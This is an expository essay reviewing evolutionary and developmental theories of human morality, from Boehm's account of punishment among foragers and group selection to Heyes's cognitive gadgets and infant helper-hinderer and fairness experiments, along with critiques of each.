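In *The moral consequences of social selection*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that punishment was central to the evolution of the moral sense. In his account, our ancestors came to judge themselves because their neighbours might otherwise have killed them.

Chimpanzees and bonobos live in hierarchies, although subordinates sometimes gang up on a male who goes too far. Boehm thinks that human subordinates went much further about 250,000 years ago, when people in Africa began to hunt medium-sized animals such as antelope regularly. An antelope, unlike an elephant, can't feed everyone if the dominant males take what they want, so bands had to keep would-be dominant males in check, and hunters had weapons that could kill even the strongest man. Men inclined to bully who could restrain themselves would then have left more descendants than equally aggressive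 men who couldn't. Boehm calls the mechanism of restraint an evolutionary conscience. It makes people internalise the group's rules and feel shame at breaking them, though it also lets them cheat a little when they can profit from it.

His evidence is a survey of 50 societies of mobile foragers, chosen to resemble those of the late Pleistocene. Ethnographers had reported that groups killed offenders in 24 of them. The survey lists 45 reports, classified by offence:

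| Offence | Reports |
|---|---|
| Intimidating the group | 21 |
| Sexual transgression | 6 |
| Breaking a taboo and endangering the group | 5 |
| Theft, or cheating over meat | 2 |
| Other offences | 4 |
| Offence not specified | 7 |

Boehm predicts that a 10,000-year record would show executions of bullies in every such society, since most ethnographies cover only about a century and leave much out. Milder punishments are more common. All ten societies in a subsample punished theft, and about half punished lying and cheating.

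The survey makes it credible that foragers kill people who threaten the group, but it is weaker evidence that these killings produced conscience. Eleven of the 21 reports of intimidation concern malicious sorcery, and neighbours can believe an innocent person guilty of sorcery. If bands often killed people who were merely unpopular or unlucky, self-control would have offered less protection. The number of societies with executions is also a poor guide to how many people were executed, or whether they had already had children. Boehm's account works better for bullying than for everyday free riding, for which people were rarely killed. He suggests that people dealt with cheats mainly by avoiding them.

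### Rival tribes

Selection between groups, as in Darwin's remark about loyal tribes, can in principle favour helping even if helpers have fewer children than non-helpers in every group. Take two tribes of 100 people, one with 80 helpers and the other with 20. Suppose everyone would otherwise have two children. Each helper gives up one, which lets the tribe raise three more, shared equally among all its members. In the more helpful tribe, helpers average 3.4 children and the others 4.4. In the less helpful tribe, the averages are 1.6 and 2.6. If children take after their parents, the proportion of helpers falls in both tribes, from 80% to 76% and from 20% to 13%. But the more helpful tribe has 360 children and the other only 240, so helpers rise from 50% to nearly 51% of the whole population.

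The standard objection is that this advantage depends on the tribes staying different. If people move between them until each has 50 helpers, the proportion of helpers drops to about 42% in one generation. Forager families often change bands and marry into other bands, so Boehm does not rely on selection between groups. Free riders also keep gaining on helpers inside each group, however well the group does. *The natural selection of altruistic traits* suggests that egalitarian customs could have weakened both effects by making members of a band behave more alike, increasing the differences between bands and removing most of what free riders stood to gain.

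A more general reply appeals to culture. A woman who marries into another tribe brings her genes with her, but she may well adopt its customs. If newcomers copy the majority and the majority punishes those who don't, tribes can exchange members for centuries and still have different norms. Richerson (2003) and his co-authors argue that culture resembles genetic inheritance in many ways, since people pass it on and vary in what they learn. Selection can then act on learned differences between groups. Norms that help a group prosper spread as the group grows or as its neighbours imitate it.

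But punishing people takes effort and can be dangerous, so everyone has a reason to leave it to someone else. The group could punish those who fail to punish, but then someone must punish those who fail to do that, and so on. Tomasello and colleagues mention two ways out. When a whole group punishes together, each member may bear only a negligible share of the effort and risk, and people can avoid those who never join in, which is easy and fairly safe. Punishment also takes less effort as it succeeds, because fewer people break the rules, whereas helping takes effort every time.

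Once a group has norms and punishes violations, people who learn the local rules quickly will do better than those who keep getting into trouble. Genes that make such learning easier can then spread through selection between individuals, without genetic differences between groups. This is the central idea of gene-culture accounts of morality. *Some Questions About The Evolution of Morality* (Stich, 2008) describes a psychological model, developed with Chandra Sripada, of what this process might have produced. One mechanism identifies the norms that people around the child enforce. Another stores these norms and motivates the child to follow them and to punish those who don't, even when there is nothing to gain. On this model, humans inherit the capacity to feel bound by norms but have to learn the norms themselves.

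These accounts can explain why people feel strongly about food taboos and funerals, which don't obviously contribute much to cooperation. They have more trouble explaining why moral systems everywhere give so much weight to cooperation, because punishment can keep almost any rule in place, including a harmful one. Competition between groups might weed out the worst rules. Tomasello and colleagues think norms favored cooperation from the start because they grew out of judgments about good and bad partners. They also point out that selection between cultures can explain why some norms prevailed over others, but that it could only happen among people who could already create norms.

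### When prudence fails

Someone who cooperates only out of self-interest has to care about the future, and people often don't care enough. The philosopher Richard Joyce bases his account of moral judgment on this weakness. According to Singer's (2006) review of Joyce's *The Evolution of Morality*, Joyce thinks moral judgment motivates people when prudence may fail. A woman tempted to let a friend down may discount what the friendship will be worth in ten years, but she is less likely to let the friend down if she thinks it would be wrong. Other people can also see that she is reliable, which makes her a more attractive partner.

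Moral judgments could not do this if people felt free to ignore them. Joyce holds that they have a "practical clout" that applies to people whatever they want. In his example, a man eating alone in front of his television may ignore table manners, but he may not kill someone on a deserted moor, even if he could hide the body in a disused well. Behme, who also reviewed the book, replies that the cases may seem different only because murder has a victim. Joyce explains the clout as a useful illusion in which we project our emotions onto the world, so that wrongness seems to belong to the act itself.

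Stich doubts the role Joyce gives guilt. People usually feel guilty after doing wrong, when it is too late to prevent it. They might hold back because they expect to feel guilty, but Stich does not recognise this in his own decisions to return a lost wallet or avoid a convenient lie, and his students mostly reported the same. An informal survey of students proves little, and Joyce's main claim would survive if moral judgment itself motivated people. Stich's objection about the content of morality is more serious. Joyce's "hunch" is that reciprocity started the evolution of the moral sense, but rules about sex, food, the dead and deference to superiors are as widespread as rules about returning favours. If the moral sense evolved to correct short-sightedness about cooperation, that would explain why people keep promises much better than it would explain why they refuse pork.

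### Choosing sides

Joyce and Boehm mainly explain why people control themselves. But people also condemn strangers for acts that don't affect them. DeScioli and Kurzban complain in *Mysteries of morality* (2009) that evolutionary theorists since Darwin have neglected this. To explain it, they proposed in *A solution to the mysteries of morality* (2013) that moral judgment evolved to help bystanders choose sides in other people's conflicts.

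Suppose two men in a village quarrel over a goat, and each asks the neighbours for support. If the neighbours all back the more powerful man, the quarrel ends quickly, but he learns that he can take anyone's goat. If they back their own friends, the village may split into two equal camps and a petty dispute may become a brawl. DeScioli (2016), in *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment*, argues that moral rules avoid both problems. If everyone opposes whichever man did something wrong, nearly the whole village ends up on the same side and the fight is short. Because the neighbours judge acts rather than people, the winner of this dispute may lose the next one.

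The theory explains why people value impartiality, why they sometimes turn against their own friends, and why they argue so fiercely about rules, which determine who will win future disputes. DeScioli adds that people judge actions in ways that make little sense if morality exists to promote welfare. Most people think it wrong to push one person off a footbridge to save five others. In an experiment by Kurzban, DeScioli and Fein, participants were more willing to kill one brother to save five brothers than to kill one stranger to save five strangers. If people were following a rough rule for protecting others, they should have been most reluctant to sacrifice a relative. Other studies have found that people condemn acts they consider harmless, and that they punish more to give offenders what they deserve than to deter them.

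These findings are a problem for any theory in which moral judgment simply calculates benefits, but partner choice need not be such a theory. People may look for partners who keep to rules because someone who would sacrifice them whenever it produced a greater total benefit is a risky companion. The content of moral rules is also a problem for the side-taking theory. Any shared rule would coordinate bystanders equally well, and DeScioli notes that a rule against stealing and a rule against refusing to share could lead them to opposite sides in the same dispute. By that reasoning, a rule to oppose the taller man would also work, yet most societies have rules against killing and assault. DeScioli reports that people promote the rules that benefit them, and nearly everyone benefits from a rule against murder, but if that is why such rules are common, then people's welfare does shape morality.

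It is also unclear how moral side-taking began. A single bystander who followed a rule while everyone else backed their friends would anger their own friends and gain nothing. DeScioli recognises that the best way to choose sides depends on what others are doing, and that people still often support the powerful or their allies. The theory may therefore be better at explaining how condemnation spread and why it persists than how the first moral judgments arose.

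### Why none of this requires a moral baby

Most of these accounts put obligation well after infancy. Tomasello expects children to feel bound by commitments from about age three, and by group norms between three and five. Joyce thinks that moral judgment and guilt require language, which excludes infants as well as chimpanzees, although he allows that humans may have an innate readiness to form moral concepts. In Sripada and Stich's model, children cannot feel bound by a norm until they have learned it from those around them. DeScioli observes in the Center for Humans and Nature's *Morality* that children are nice to others before they have adult-like moral judgment, and takes this as evidence that kindness and morality are separate. Boehm gives no age, but a conscience that keeps people out of trouble would be of little use to babies, because bands would not punish them for greed.

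All of these theories could accommodate either a reliable preference for helpers in infants or no preference at all. Tomasello distinguishes choosing a good partner, which one individual can do alone, from holding a partner to account, which requires two people who both recognise the standard. A baby who reaches for the helper might be choosing a partner without thinking that the hinderer broke any rule. Tomasello would find it harder to explain one-year-olds who protested on behalf of a stranger, or who behaved as if they owed something to a person they had never done anything with.

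Babies may have had their own evolutionary reasons for noticing who is helpful. Tomasello's original account concerned adults who foraged together. The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, building on work by Sarah Hrdy, argued instead that human cooperative skills began with infants, who had to win care and attention from several adults. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017), in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, try to combine the two accounts. If Hawkes is right, the ability to tell willing carers from unwilling ones might have helped infants survive long before they were old enough to have obligations to others.

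## Morality as a product of general abilities, culture and upbringing

Humans can read, play chess and drive cars, although natural selection never favoured any of these activities. People manage them by putting older abilities to new uses and by learning from others. Several philosophers and psychologists think morality began in much the same way. In their view, our ancestors evolved intelligence, emotions and a talent for learning from each other, and moral ideas came later, from culture or from each child's own experience.

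### Intelligence, emotion and rules

In *The Difference of Being Human* (2010), the biologist Francisco Ayala separated the capacity to judge actions as right or wrong from the codes by which people judge them. He argued that the capacity follows from three others: foreseeing the consequences of one's actions, valuing some outcomes above others, and choosing between courses of action. Selection favoured these abilities because they were useful for other purposes, such as making tools. Once people had all three, they could not help judging what they did. Moral judgment would then be a by-product of intelligence, and moral codes would come from cultural traditions.

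Darwin also thought that conscience needed memory and intelligence, but he saw them as additions to social instincts. A nativist can object that Ayala's three abilities are not enough without something like those instincts. A chess player foresees the consequences of a move, values some positions above others and chooses between them, yet does not think it wrong to lose a bishop. The three abilities explain how people can evaluate actions, but not why some evaluations feel binding or why so many of them concern harm and fairness. If Ayala attributes the content of morality to culture, he needs to explain why different cultures arrived at similar concerns.

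The philosopher Jesse Prinz put more weight on emotion in *Is Morality Innate?* (2008). He held that people who think stealing is wrong are disposed to feel angry at thieves, and guilty if they themselves steal. Such feelings need not have evolved for morality. Guilt, for instance, could start as the sadness of a child whose parents have withdrawn their affection. Parents attach these feelings to particular acts by punishing the child, becoming cold or pointing out how the victim feels. Prinz also argued that moral rules vary too much for any specific rule to be innate, since societies have disagreed even about who may be killed.

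Nativists can answer the argument from variation, because Sripada and Stich's model, in which children have to learn norms, also predicts variation. Training is also a poor explanation unless it accounts for the distinctions children make. Parents scold children for making a mess as well as for hitting, yet most three- and four-year-olds say that hitting would be wrong even if adults allowed it. Prinz could reply that parents mention a victim only when there is one. Dahl and Srinivasan note that families strongly encourage one-year-olds when they help and strongly disapprove when they hit. Children could therefore learn the distinction from how adults respond, although this does not prove that they do.

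The philosophers Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon argued in *Evolution of Morality* (2010) that the claim "morality evolved" can mean three things. The first is that some ingredients of moral psychology evolved, such as certain emotions, which is true but tells us little. The second is that humans evolved a capacity for norms in general, which Machery and Mallon found plausible because norms exist in every known society. The third is that humans evolved a capacity for distinctively moral norms, which people treat as more serious than etiquette and independent of anyone's authority. Machery and Mallon thought the evidence for this was weak. A society could have strict norms about greetings, food and killing without dividing them into moral and conventional ones.

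The best nativist reply is that children do distinguish moral rules from conventions. *Human infants are aroused and concerned by moral transgressions* (Kassecker, Verschoor and Schmidt, 2023) cites many studies, in Western and non-Western societies, in which children of three or four treat harmful acts as more serious than breaches of convention. By that age, however, children have heard a great deal about hitting and table manners, so they may have learned the distinction. Kassecker and colleagues looked for it in children who could barely talk.

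### A torn picture

Their experiment used a film of two women, an instructor and an actor, with a picture and two tools. Seventy-two 18-month-olds each watched one of three versions, 24 infants per version. In the first, the instructor told the actor not to destroy the picture, because that would make her sad. In the second, she told the actor to destroy it with the upper tool, and in the third, with the lower tool. In every version, the actor then tore the picture with the lower tool. All three groups saw the same act, but it was harmful in the first version, merely the wrong method in the second and correct in the third.

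The infants' pupils widened by an average of 0.16 millimetres after the harmful act, 0.04 after the use of the wrong tool and 0.07 after the use of the correct one. Wider pupils are a sign of arousal. A third of the infants who saw the harmful act also looked or sounded concerned, compared with one infant who saw the correct tool used and none who saw the wrong one used. Surprise does not easily explain this pattern, because the actor disobeyed the instructor in both the harmful and the wrong-tool versions. The infants had also apparently followed the conversation, since they looked more towards the upper tool before the actor reached for one if the instructor had asked for it.

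This is good evidence that 18-month-olds can work out from a conversation that an act will upset someone, but weaker evidence that they think the actor did wrong. Only the instructor in the first version used the word "sad". Kassecker and colleagues took their baseline measure of pupil size after she had said it, and the groups did not differ at that point, so the word alone had no lasting effect. But when the picture tore, the infants may have just remembered that she would be sad and felt sorry for her. A useful control would be a version in which the wind tears the picture. If infants were just as concerned then, they would be responding to her loss and not to a transgression.

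Kassecker and colleagues call for replication in larger samples and suggest testing whether infants distinguish intentional from accidental harm. The infants' reactions count against the idea that concern about harm emerges only in preschool. But even if the result holds up, it leaves open how the infants came to have this concern, because by 18 months they have been hurt, comforted and told "no" many times.

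### A culturally inherited gadget

The Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes doubts that humans evolved a special capacity for norms, a claim even Machery and Mallon found plausible. She has argued that several distinctively human ways of thinking, including language and the understanding of other minds, are "cognitive gadgets". Children build these gadgets from older, genetically inherited parts by interacting with people who already have them, much as they learn to read. Gadgets can still be well designed because selection acts on culture instead of genes, as the versions that work better spread from person to person.

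In *Is morality a gadget?*, Heyes (2019) distinguishes three sources of human development: information carried in the genes (nature), what individuals find out for themselves (nurture), and what they learn from other people who already know it (culture). The detoxification of bitter cassava is an example of culture. People in West Africa scrape, grate, wash and boil it, and a child who tried to discover this method alone would almost certainly die of cyanide poisoning first.

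In social matters, nurture and culture are easy to confuse. Heyes counts only learning from others as cultural, since only then does the learner's competence depend on the teacher's. Children need to see faces in order to recognise them by their overall arrangement, but they would learn this just as well by seeing people who had lost the ability through brain injury, so they are learning about those people rather than from them. To learn to read aloud, however, a child must hear the words from someone who can read them. Similarly, a child who discovers by watching playground fights that hitting makes people cry is learning about others, while a child who picks up her father's conviction that hitting is wrong is learning from him.

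A father can teach his daughter norms without trying to. If he gets upset when she keeps all the toys, his reaction punishes her, and in this way norms "leak" out of the people who hold them. Heyes cites a study by Chalik and Rhodes in which parents and their four-year-olds talked about a picture book. The parents were equally likely to say that members of the child's own group and of another group should be helped and not harmed. But they mentioned fairness more often when explaining why this applied to the child's own group, probably without realizing it.

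Heyes argues that the girl could keep sharing after her father is no longer there to approve, because even rats and pigeons can go on for a long time doing what experimenters once rewarded, especially if the reward came only some of the time. Her father saw only some of her sharing, so his approval was also occasional. In a community that values sharing, other adults will also smile at her, and her playmates' delight may become rewarding in itself. She could acquire a lasting habit this way without understanding that anyone approved of her. Heyes grants that such a habit is not yet a general norm of sharing.

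Heyes questions whether even empathy is innate. She points out that in the 1971 experiment, newborns cried more at a recording of their own crying than at another newborn's, and less at a six-month-old's. An inherited concern for others should produce neither pattern. But babies hear themselves cry when they are distressed, so they might learn to associate the sound with distress, and their own cries would then affect them most. The result for their own cries is uncertain, however, because Martin and Clark reported in 1982 that calm newborns cried at another newborn's cry but hardly responded to their own. Heyes has firmer evidence that experience can change empathy in adults. In one experiment, people saw someone grimace while they were smiling, or smile while they were grimacing, only 16 times. Afterwards they were more likely than others to smile at a grimace.

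In the 2019 article, Heyes says that she tried to find out whether morality is a gadget and failed, partly because researchers so readily treat early abilities as innate. In a later article she committed herself to a theory of norms, which Monsó and Moore (2023) summarise in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*. The theory has three elements: people act in ways that win approval (compliance), they react well to behaviour they like and badly to behaviour they don't (enforcement), and they talk about what is appropriate (commentary). According to the theory, young children manage compliance and enforcement with kinds of learning that many animals share, and they learn to reason explicitly about right and wrong from commentary.

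In that article, Heyes (2022), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, uses Sripada and Stich's model as her main example of nativism. They argued that norms exist in every society, affect survival and reproduction, appear early in childhood without teaching, and motivate people who have nothing to gain. Heyes thinks that none of this requires an innate mechanism for norms:

- Societies with similar problems may have found roughly similar solutions, and the solutions are only roughly similar.
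- Reading is important in most societies, but it is too recent for humans to have evolved a mechanism for it.
- Children who receive no lessons in norms still see how adults react.
- People willingly pay to punish strangers in economic games, where an experimenter is watching, but in everyday life they rarely do so when nobody is looking.

Heyes also cites evidence that children confuse what is common with what is right. When researchers told children aged four to thirteen that a group usually listened to a certain kind of music, the children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some said it was "not allowed". She argues that a mechanism that evolved to detect rules should not make this mistake. In other experiments, adults rated faces or pieces of music and then learned whether other people agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, as money does, and disagreement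 activated areas that process punishment, as electric shocks do. Heyes infers that people learn norms with the same general learning processes they use to learn where to find food.

Nativists can answer both points. Where most people obey the rules, common behavior is a good guide to what is required, so an evolved mechanism for learning norms might well rely on frequency, even if this sometimes led to mistakes. The brain's reward system also responds to food, and hunger is not a product of culture. Selection could have made other people's approval rewarding by connecting it to this existing system. Heyes allows for something like this because she accepts that genetic evolution may have made small adjustments to abilities we share with other animals, so the dispute is partly about how large those adjustments were.

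The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised a different objection, suggesting that people may think about norms in the same way as they think about anything else. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, her reply to critics, Heyes concedes that he may be right and that little rigorous research bears on the question. If he is, morality would be a body of learned beliefs whose content still came from culture, but people would have no special cognitive gadget for thinking about it.

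### Children as moral thinkers

Heyes and Prinz both emphasise what adults pass on to children. Constructivists think this makes children too passive. According to Dahl and Killen, children build their moral concepts, rather than inheriting or copying them, by interpreting their experiences of being hurt, helped, comforted and refused. They also come to judge the rules they have been given. Constructivism can therefore explain moral change, which other theories tend to neglect. Dahl and Srinivasan point out that societies which once accepted slavery and torture now forbid both, partly because young people rejected their elders' views. Such objections would be hard to explain if children simply absorbed the norms around them.

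Children also continue to revise their ideas of fairness. Dahl and Killen describe research in which children divided resources between a character who had a lot and one who had little. Three- and four-year-olds gave both the same amount, although they thought it acceptable for another child to give more to the poorer one. Five- and six-year-olds gave more to the poorer one themselves. Other studies tested whether four- to six-year-olds would reward good work that went against gender stereotypes, with boys making dolls and girls making trucks. Children who understood that other people can hold false beliefs rewarded such work, while those who did not yet understand this tended not to.

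A nativist can accept all of this and still argue that children in very different families may come to care about people's welfare because they all start from the same unlearned evaluations. A constructivist can answer that they all start from similar experiences, since every child who survives has been hurt and looked after. Dahl and Killen ask how moral concepts develop rather than trying to settle this dispute, which makes constructivism hard to test directly against nativism. But the two sides disagree about the continuity between infants' preferences and later moral judgment. If six-month-olds' preferences are the core of later morality, infants with stronger preferences might be expected to make firmer or earlier moral judgments as children. If moral judgment develops mainly from other sources, the early preferences may predict very little.

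In *A sociomoral quarrel*, Ruffman and Kong (2026) review the main kinds of evidence for an innate moral core, including studies of empathy, helpers and hinderers, fairness and the distinction between moral and conventional rules. They find in each case that the results either do not replicate well enough or do not require moral understanding. They place the first clear moral insight at 18 to 24 months, when children begin to recognise themselves and to distinguish themselves from others. A child needs this distinction to understand that another person is sad when the child is not, and to feel for that person.

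The reasoning is attractive because it explains why a baby who cries along with another may not be concerned about it. Kassecker and colleagues' findings fit the proposed age quite well, as only a third of their 18-month-olds showed concern. But in 2011, Roth-Hanania, Davidov and Zahn-Waxler reported signs of concern in infants between 8 and 16 months, most of whom would have been too young to recognise themselves in a mirror. Ruffman and Kong would have to explain these signs as distress or curiosity, or accept that some concern for others requires less self-awareness than they think.

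Their criterion is also easier to meet than Dahl and Killen's, since a toddler can feel sorry for a crying friend without judging anyone. A late start doesn't show that morality is learned either, because self-recognition may depend on maturation, and concern for others might then follow with little teaching. To show that moral content comes from experience, researchers need evidence that children with different experiences develop differently.

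### Siblings, daycare and fair shares

Most of this evidence comes from looking-time studies of whether infants expect a character to divide things equally between two others. Jessica Sommerville, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, has argued that infants acquire this expectation partly through sharing. In a 2017 study, she and Talee Ziv tested 150 infants aged 6 to 15 months with equal (2:2) and unequal (3:1) divisions. The youngest infants showed no sign of expecting equality, and the expectation emerged between 6 and 12 months. Around the age when it emerged, infants who had begun to share in everyday life were more likely to expect equality. Among the older infants, those who had siblings or who gave things when asked paid more attention to the unfair division.

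Infants might have learned to expect fair shares by giving and receiving, but the expectation could also have come first and encouraged them to share. *Fairness Expectations and Altruistic Sharing in 15-Month-Old Human Infants*, an earlier paper by Marco Schmidt and Sommerville, raised the second possibility, noting that infants often judge events by a principle before they can act on it.

Researchers also disagree about the age at which infants begin to expect equal shares. *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy* puts it at about 10 months, based on Ziv and Sommerville's study and one from another laboratory that started at a later age. Buyukozer Dawkins, Sloane and Baillargeon (2019), in *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?*, suspected that younger infants had failed because the scenes were too complicated. They tested 120 nine-month-olds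 with just two cookies and two puppets, and the infants looked longer when one puppet got both. If their suspicion is right, the ability to follow the scene, rather than the expectation itself, might be what develops around the first birthday. However, the infants may have been responding to one puppet being left out entirely rather than to the inequality.

Later studies have found different roles for siblings and daycare. Meristo, Szepanski and Strid (2025), in *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers*, showed 54 Swedish 18-month-olds a mouse delivering four bananas to two monkeys, then an equal and an unequal division side by side. Toddlers who attended preschool spent about 66% of their looking time on the unequal division, and the others about 54%. However, only 12 of the toddlers attended preschool, and their parents had chosen to send them, so the families may have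 differed in other ways. Siblings made no significant difference, and the trend was opposite to what would be expected if they helped toddlers learn fairness. It also made no difference how often parents talked about thoughts, wishes and feelings when they discussed moral situations in a picture book, so if toddlers learn fairness from other people, they may not learn it through this kind of conversation.

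Zeng, Gill and Sommerville (2026), in *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, asked whether infants use one kind of behaviour to predict another. In their first experiment, 160 infants aged 12 to 24 months, divided into groups of 32, watched cartoons. A yellow circle chased and hit a blue circle, and then a red square moved between them. Next, one of the three divided four strawberries between two new characters, either 2:2 or 3:1. When the protector did the sharing, infants looked at the unequal division for 16.2 seconds on average and at the equal one for 10.7. When the aggressor did the sharing, they looked longer at the equal division (13.4 seconds) than at the unequal one (9.3). Infants also seemed to expect the victim to be fair. Another group, who saw a bystander keep away from the fight, showed no clear expectation about how the bystander would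 share.

These results suggest that 12- to 24-month-olds can use a character's behavior in a fight to predict how fairly it will divide food. But Zeng and colleagues found no significant difference between the responses of infants who had seen the protector and those who had only seen the shapes move at random. The infants may have expected fairness from almost anyone and dropped that expectation for the aggressor and the bystander. They would then still be judging character, but mainly bad or doubtful character. In a second experiment, with 96 infants, the infants again expected the protector to be fair. They no longer expected the aggressor to be unfair, although they still distinguished it from the protector.

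Parents of 86 infants in the second experiment also answered questions about daycare and siblings. The researchers gave each infant one point for full-time daycare or half a point for part-time daycare, and another point for having siblings. The higher an infant's total, the more its response to the protector differed from its response to the aggressor (*p* = 0.026). Infants with full-time daycare and siblings distinguished the two characters, while infants with neither did not reliably do so. Age made no significant difference, which the researchers take to favour social experience over maturation.

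But the support is thin. The analysis was exploratory, and neither daycare nor siblings predicted the infants' responses when the researchers entered them separately. The absence of an age effect between 12 and 24 months also does not show what matured before 12 months. The studies do not agree on which kind of experience matters. Ziv and Sommerville found an effect of siblings, Meristo and colleagues found an effect of preschool but not of siblings, and Zeng and colleagues found an effect only for daycare and siblings combined. Studies with samples this small can easily miss real effects, and they can also produce chance ones.

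### Learned, or only tuned?

Even if the link between social experience and infants' expectations is real, it would be compatible with an innate moral sense. Linguists who think grammar is innate can accept that children who hear more speech tend to have larger vocabularies, since they never claimed that children are born knowing words. Similarly, experience might supply moral content, or it might help infants express an evaluation they already have.

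The Toronto results fit either explanation. An infant who has an older brother and attends full-time daycare sees many other children take toys, hit and share. She may learn from this experience that children who hit also tend to grab more than their share, which is the connection the experiment tests. Or she may have made that connection anyway, and have become better at keeping track of three characters at once. Family differences could also produce the correlation without any learning from peers, because parents who use daycare or have several children may differ from others in income, sociability or genes. Sommerville told Pereira (2026) that judgments of character are "in play really early on", which is compatible with all these possibilities.

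Cultural differences in what infants expect are more informative than differences in how strongly they expect it. In *Cross-cultural differences in early expectations about third party resource distribution*, Meristo and Zeidler (2022) tested 54 infants aged 12 to 20 months in Sweden and two Kenyan communities. The infants watched a film in which a circle gave two triangles one strawberry each or gave both strawberries to one triangle. Swedish infants looked longer at the unequal division, as in earlier Western studies. Infants from the Samburu, semi-nomadic herders whose society is strongly ranked by age and sex, looked longer at the equal one. Kikuyu infants, whose rural communities are less hierarchical and more influenced by Western schooling than the Samburu, looked at both for about the same time.

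If experience only strengthened an inborn expectation of equality, Samburu infants might have shown a weaker version of it, but not its opposite. Meristo and Zeidler suggest that people who deal with each other for years can even things out over time, so Samburu infants may often see one person get everything without knowing that someone else got everything the week before. If so, the infants are doing what Heyes calls learning about others, and no one needs to have passed on a norm to them. But each infant saw only one of the two divisions, so each group had only about ten Samburu infants. Infants also sometimes look longer at what they expect when a task is hard. Meristo and Zeidler did not observe how people in these communities share things, and they want independent confirmation of the Samburu result.

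A nativist could also accept the reversal but deny that it concerns the moral core, since one can expect favouritism without approving of it. Surian and colleagues propose that infants have a core concept of justice that includes impartiality, and people can treat others impartially without giving everyone the same amount. Equal shares might be just one application of the concept, suited to strangers with equal claims. This reply is fair, but if the inherited principle is compatible with expecting either equal or unequal shares, infants' expectation of equal shares in Western laboratories is no longer strong evidence for it.

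Researchers could distinguish learning from tuning more directly by changing infants' experience. They might randomly assign some families to play sharing games for several weeks and others to play equally lively games without sharing, then test all the infants on fairness and on following complicated scenes. If the sharing games changed only the infants' expectations of fairness, experience would probably be teaching them what to expect. If both kinds of game improved performance on every task, the infants would more likely have become better observers. A stronger test would teach infants an arbitrary rule, such as larger shares for blue characters, and measure whether they learned to expect it as readily as equal shares. If equality proved much easier to learn, the difference would be hard to explain by general learning abilities alone.

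## The case that infants have an innate moral core

Most of the evidence that experience shapes infants' ideas of fairness comes from babies near or past their first birthday. Nativists put more weight on younger babies, who have had less time to learn. Their case began with experiments that Kiley Hamlin ran as a graduate student at Yale with Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, and several other laboratories have since added evidence.

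The theory is modelled on research into how infants understand objects, numbers and other people's actions. Many psychologists think that babies start with a few unlearned principles in each of these areas, known as core knowledge, which help them learn the rest. Hamlin proposes a core of the same kind for morality. According to Surian and colleagues, the psychologist Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues credit infants with four moral principles (fairness, avoidance of harm, support for one's group, and authority) and a concept of obligation. Surian adds a concept of justice. But Susan Carey, who also believes in core knowledge, has written that evolution gave us no detector for justice, just as it gave us none for electrons.

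If babies have a moral core, they should care how characters treat each other and not merely how they move. They should do so in many situations and make some of the allowances adults make, for example for what someone intended or what the victim had done before. Nativists have tested all of these predictions.

### Helping on a hill

The climber in the 2007 experiment was a red wooden disc with large plastic eyes, fixed so that it seemed to look uphill. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* explains that the climber first moved easily up a gentle slope to a ledge and wiggled there. It then tried the steep part twice and failed, slowing as it rose and speeding up as it fell, as if pulled by gravity. On the third attempt, either the helper bumped it up to the top from below, or the hinderer bumped it down to the bottom from above. The babies watched these two events in turn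 until they habituated. The helper was a blue square and the hinderer a yellow triangle for some babies, and the reverse for others, so a liking for one shape or colour could not produce an overall preference.

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. If babies chose at random, at least this many would choose the helper in about one in 4,000 experiments at six months and one in 480 at ten months.

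To test whether babies simply like characters that push things upwards, the researchers showed 12 new babies of each age the same disc, now without eyes and never moving by itself. One character pushed it up the hill and another pushed it down. Six of the ten-month-olds and four of the six-month-olds chose the character that had pushed it up, about what guessing would produce, so upward pushing alone did not attract them. But this control removed several things at once, including the eyes, the struggle and the climber's bounce at the top. Scarf, Imuta and colleagues argued in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association* (2012) that the bounce was what babies liked.

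In a third experiment, the researchers tested whether the helper attracted babies or the hinderer repelled them. They added a neutral character that followed the same path up or down the hill without touching the climber. In each age group, seven of eight babies chose the helper over the neutral character, and seven of eight other babies chose the neutral character over the hinderer. Groups of eight are small, but together 28 of 32 babies made the predicted choice, which would happen by chance about once in 100,000 tries. A preference for characters that touch others can't explain this, because babies with that preference would have chosen the hinderer over the neutral character.

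The six-month-olds apparently chose without working out whom the climber would prefer. Unlike the ten-month-olds, they did not look reliably longer when the climber approached the hinderer. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom inferred that babies can evaluate others before they can predict how someone else will evaluate those same individuals. They took their findings to support the view that this capacity is universal and unlearned, though all of their babies came from around New Haven, so its universality remained a prediction. They also granted that much of a real moral system is beyond babies. They thought the babies' evaluations most resembled moral judgments in that the babies were bystanders, who had never met the characters and had nothing to gain or lose from what happened on the hill.

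### Boxes, balls and three-month-olds

Hamlin and Wynn also used two other stories. In the box scenario, one puppet helps another open a box, and a third jumps on the lid and slams it shut. In the ball scenario, a puppet drops its ball, and one puppet gives it back while another runs off with it. The movements have little in common with those on the hill, yet babies again tended to choose the helper. Hamlin reported in 2013 that in each of her team's studies, between 75% and 100% of infants old enough to reach chose the helper, although other laboratories have since had much less success reproducing these results.

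These scenarios also allowed a better control than the eyeless disc. The researchers replaced the puppet in need with a mechanical claw, which tugged at the lid or bounced the ball. The other puppets acted exactly as before, and the box still opened or slammed shut. Babies no longer preferred the puppet that opened the box or returned the ball. Hamlin argues that babies do not think a claw wants anything, so they do not see the puppets as helping or hindering it.

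*Three-month-olds show a negativity bias in their social evaluations* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2010) used preferential looking to test younger babies. Twelve babies watched the hill scenario, and an experimenter then held up the helper and the hinderer for 30 seconds. The babies looked at the helper for 13.1 seconds on average and at the hinderer for 6.2, and ten of the 12 looked longer at the helper. Another 12 babies saw the eyeless disc instead, and only five of them looked longer at the character that had pushed it up.

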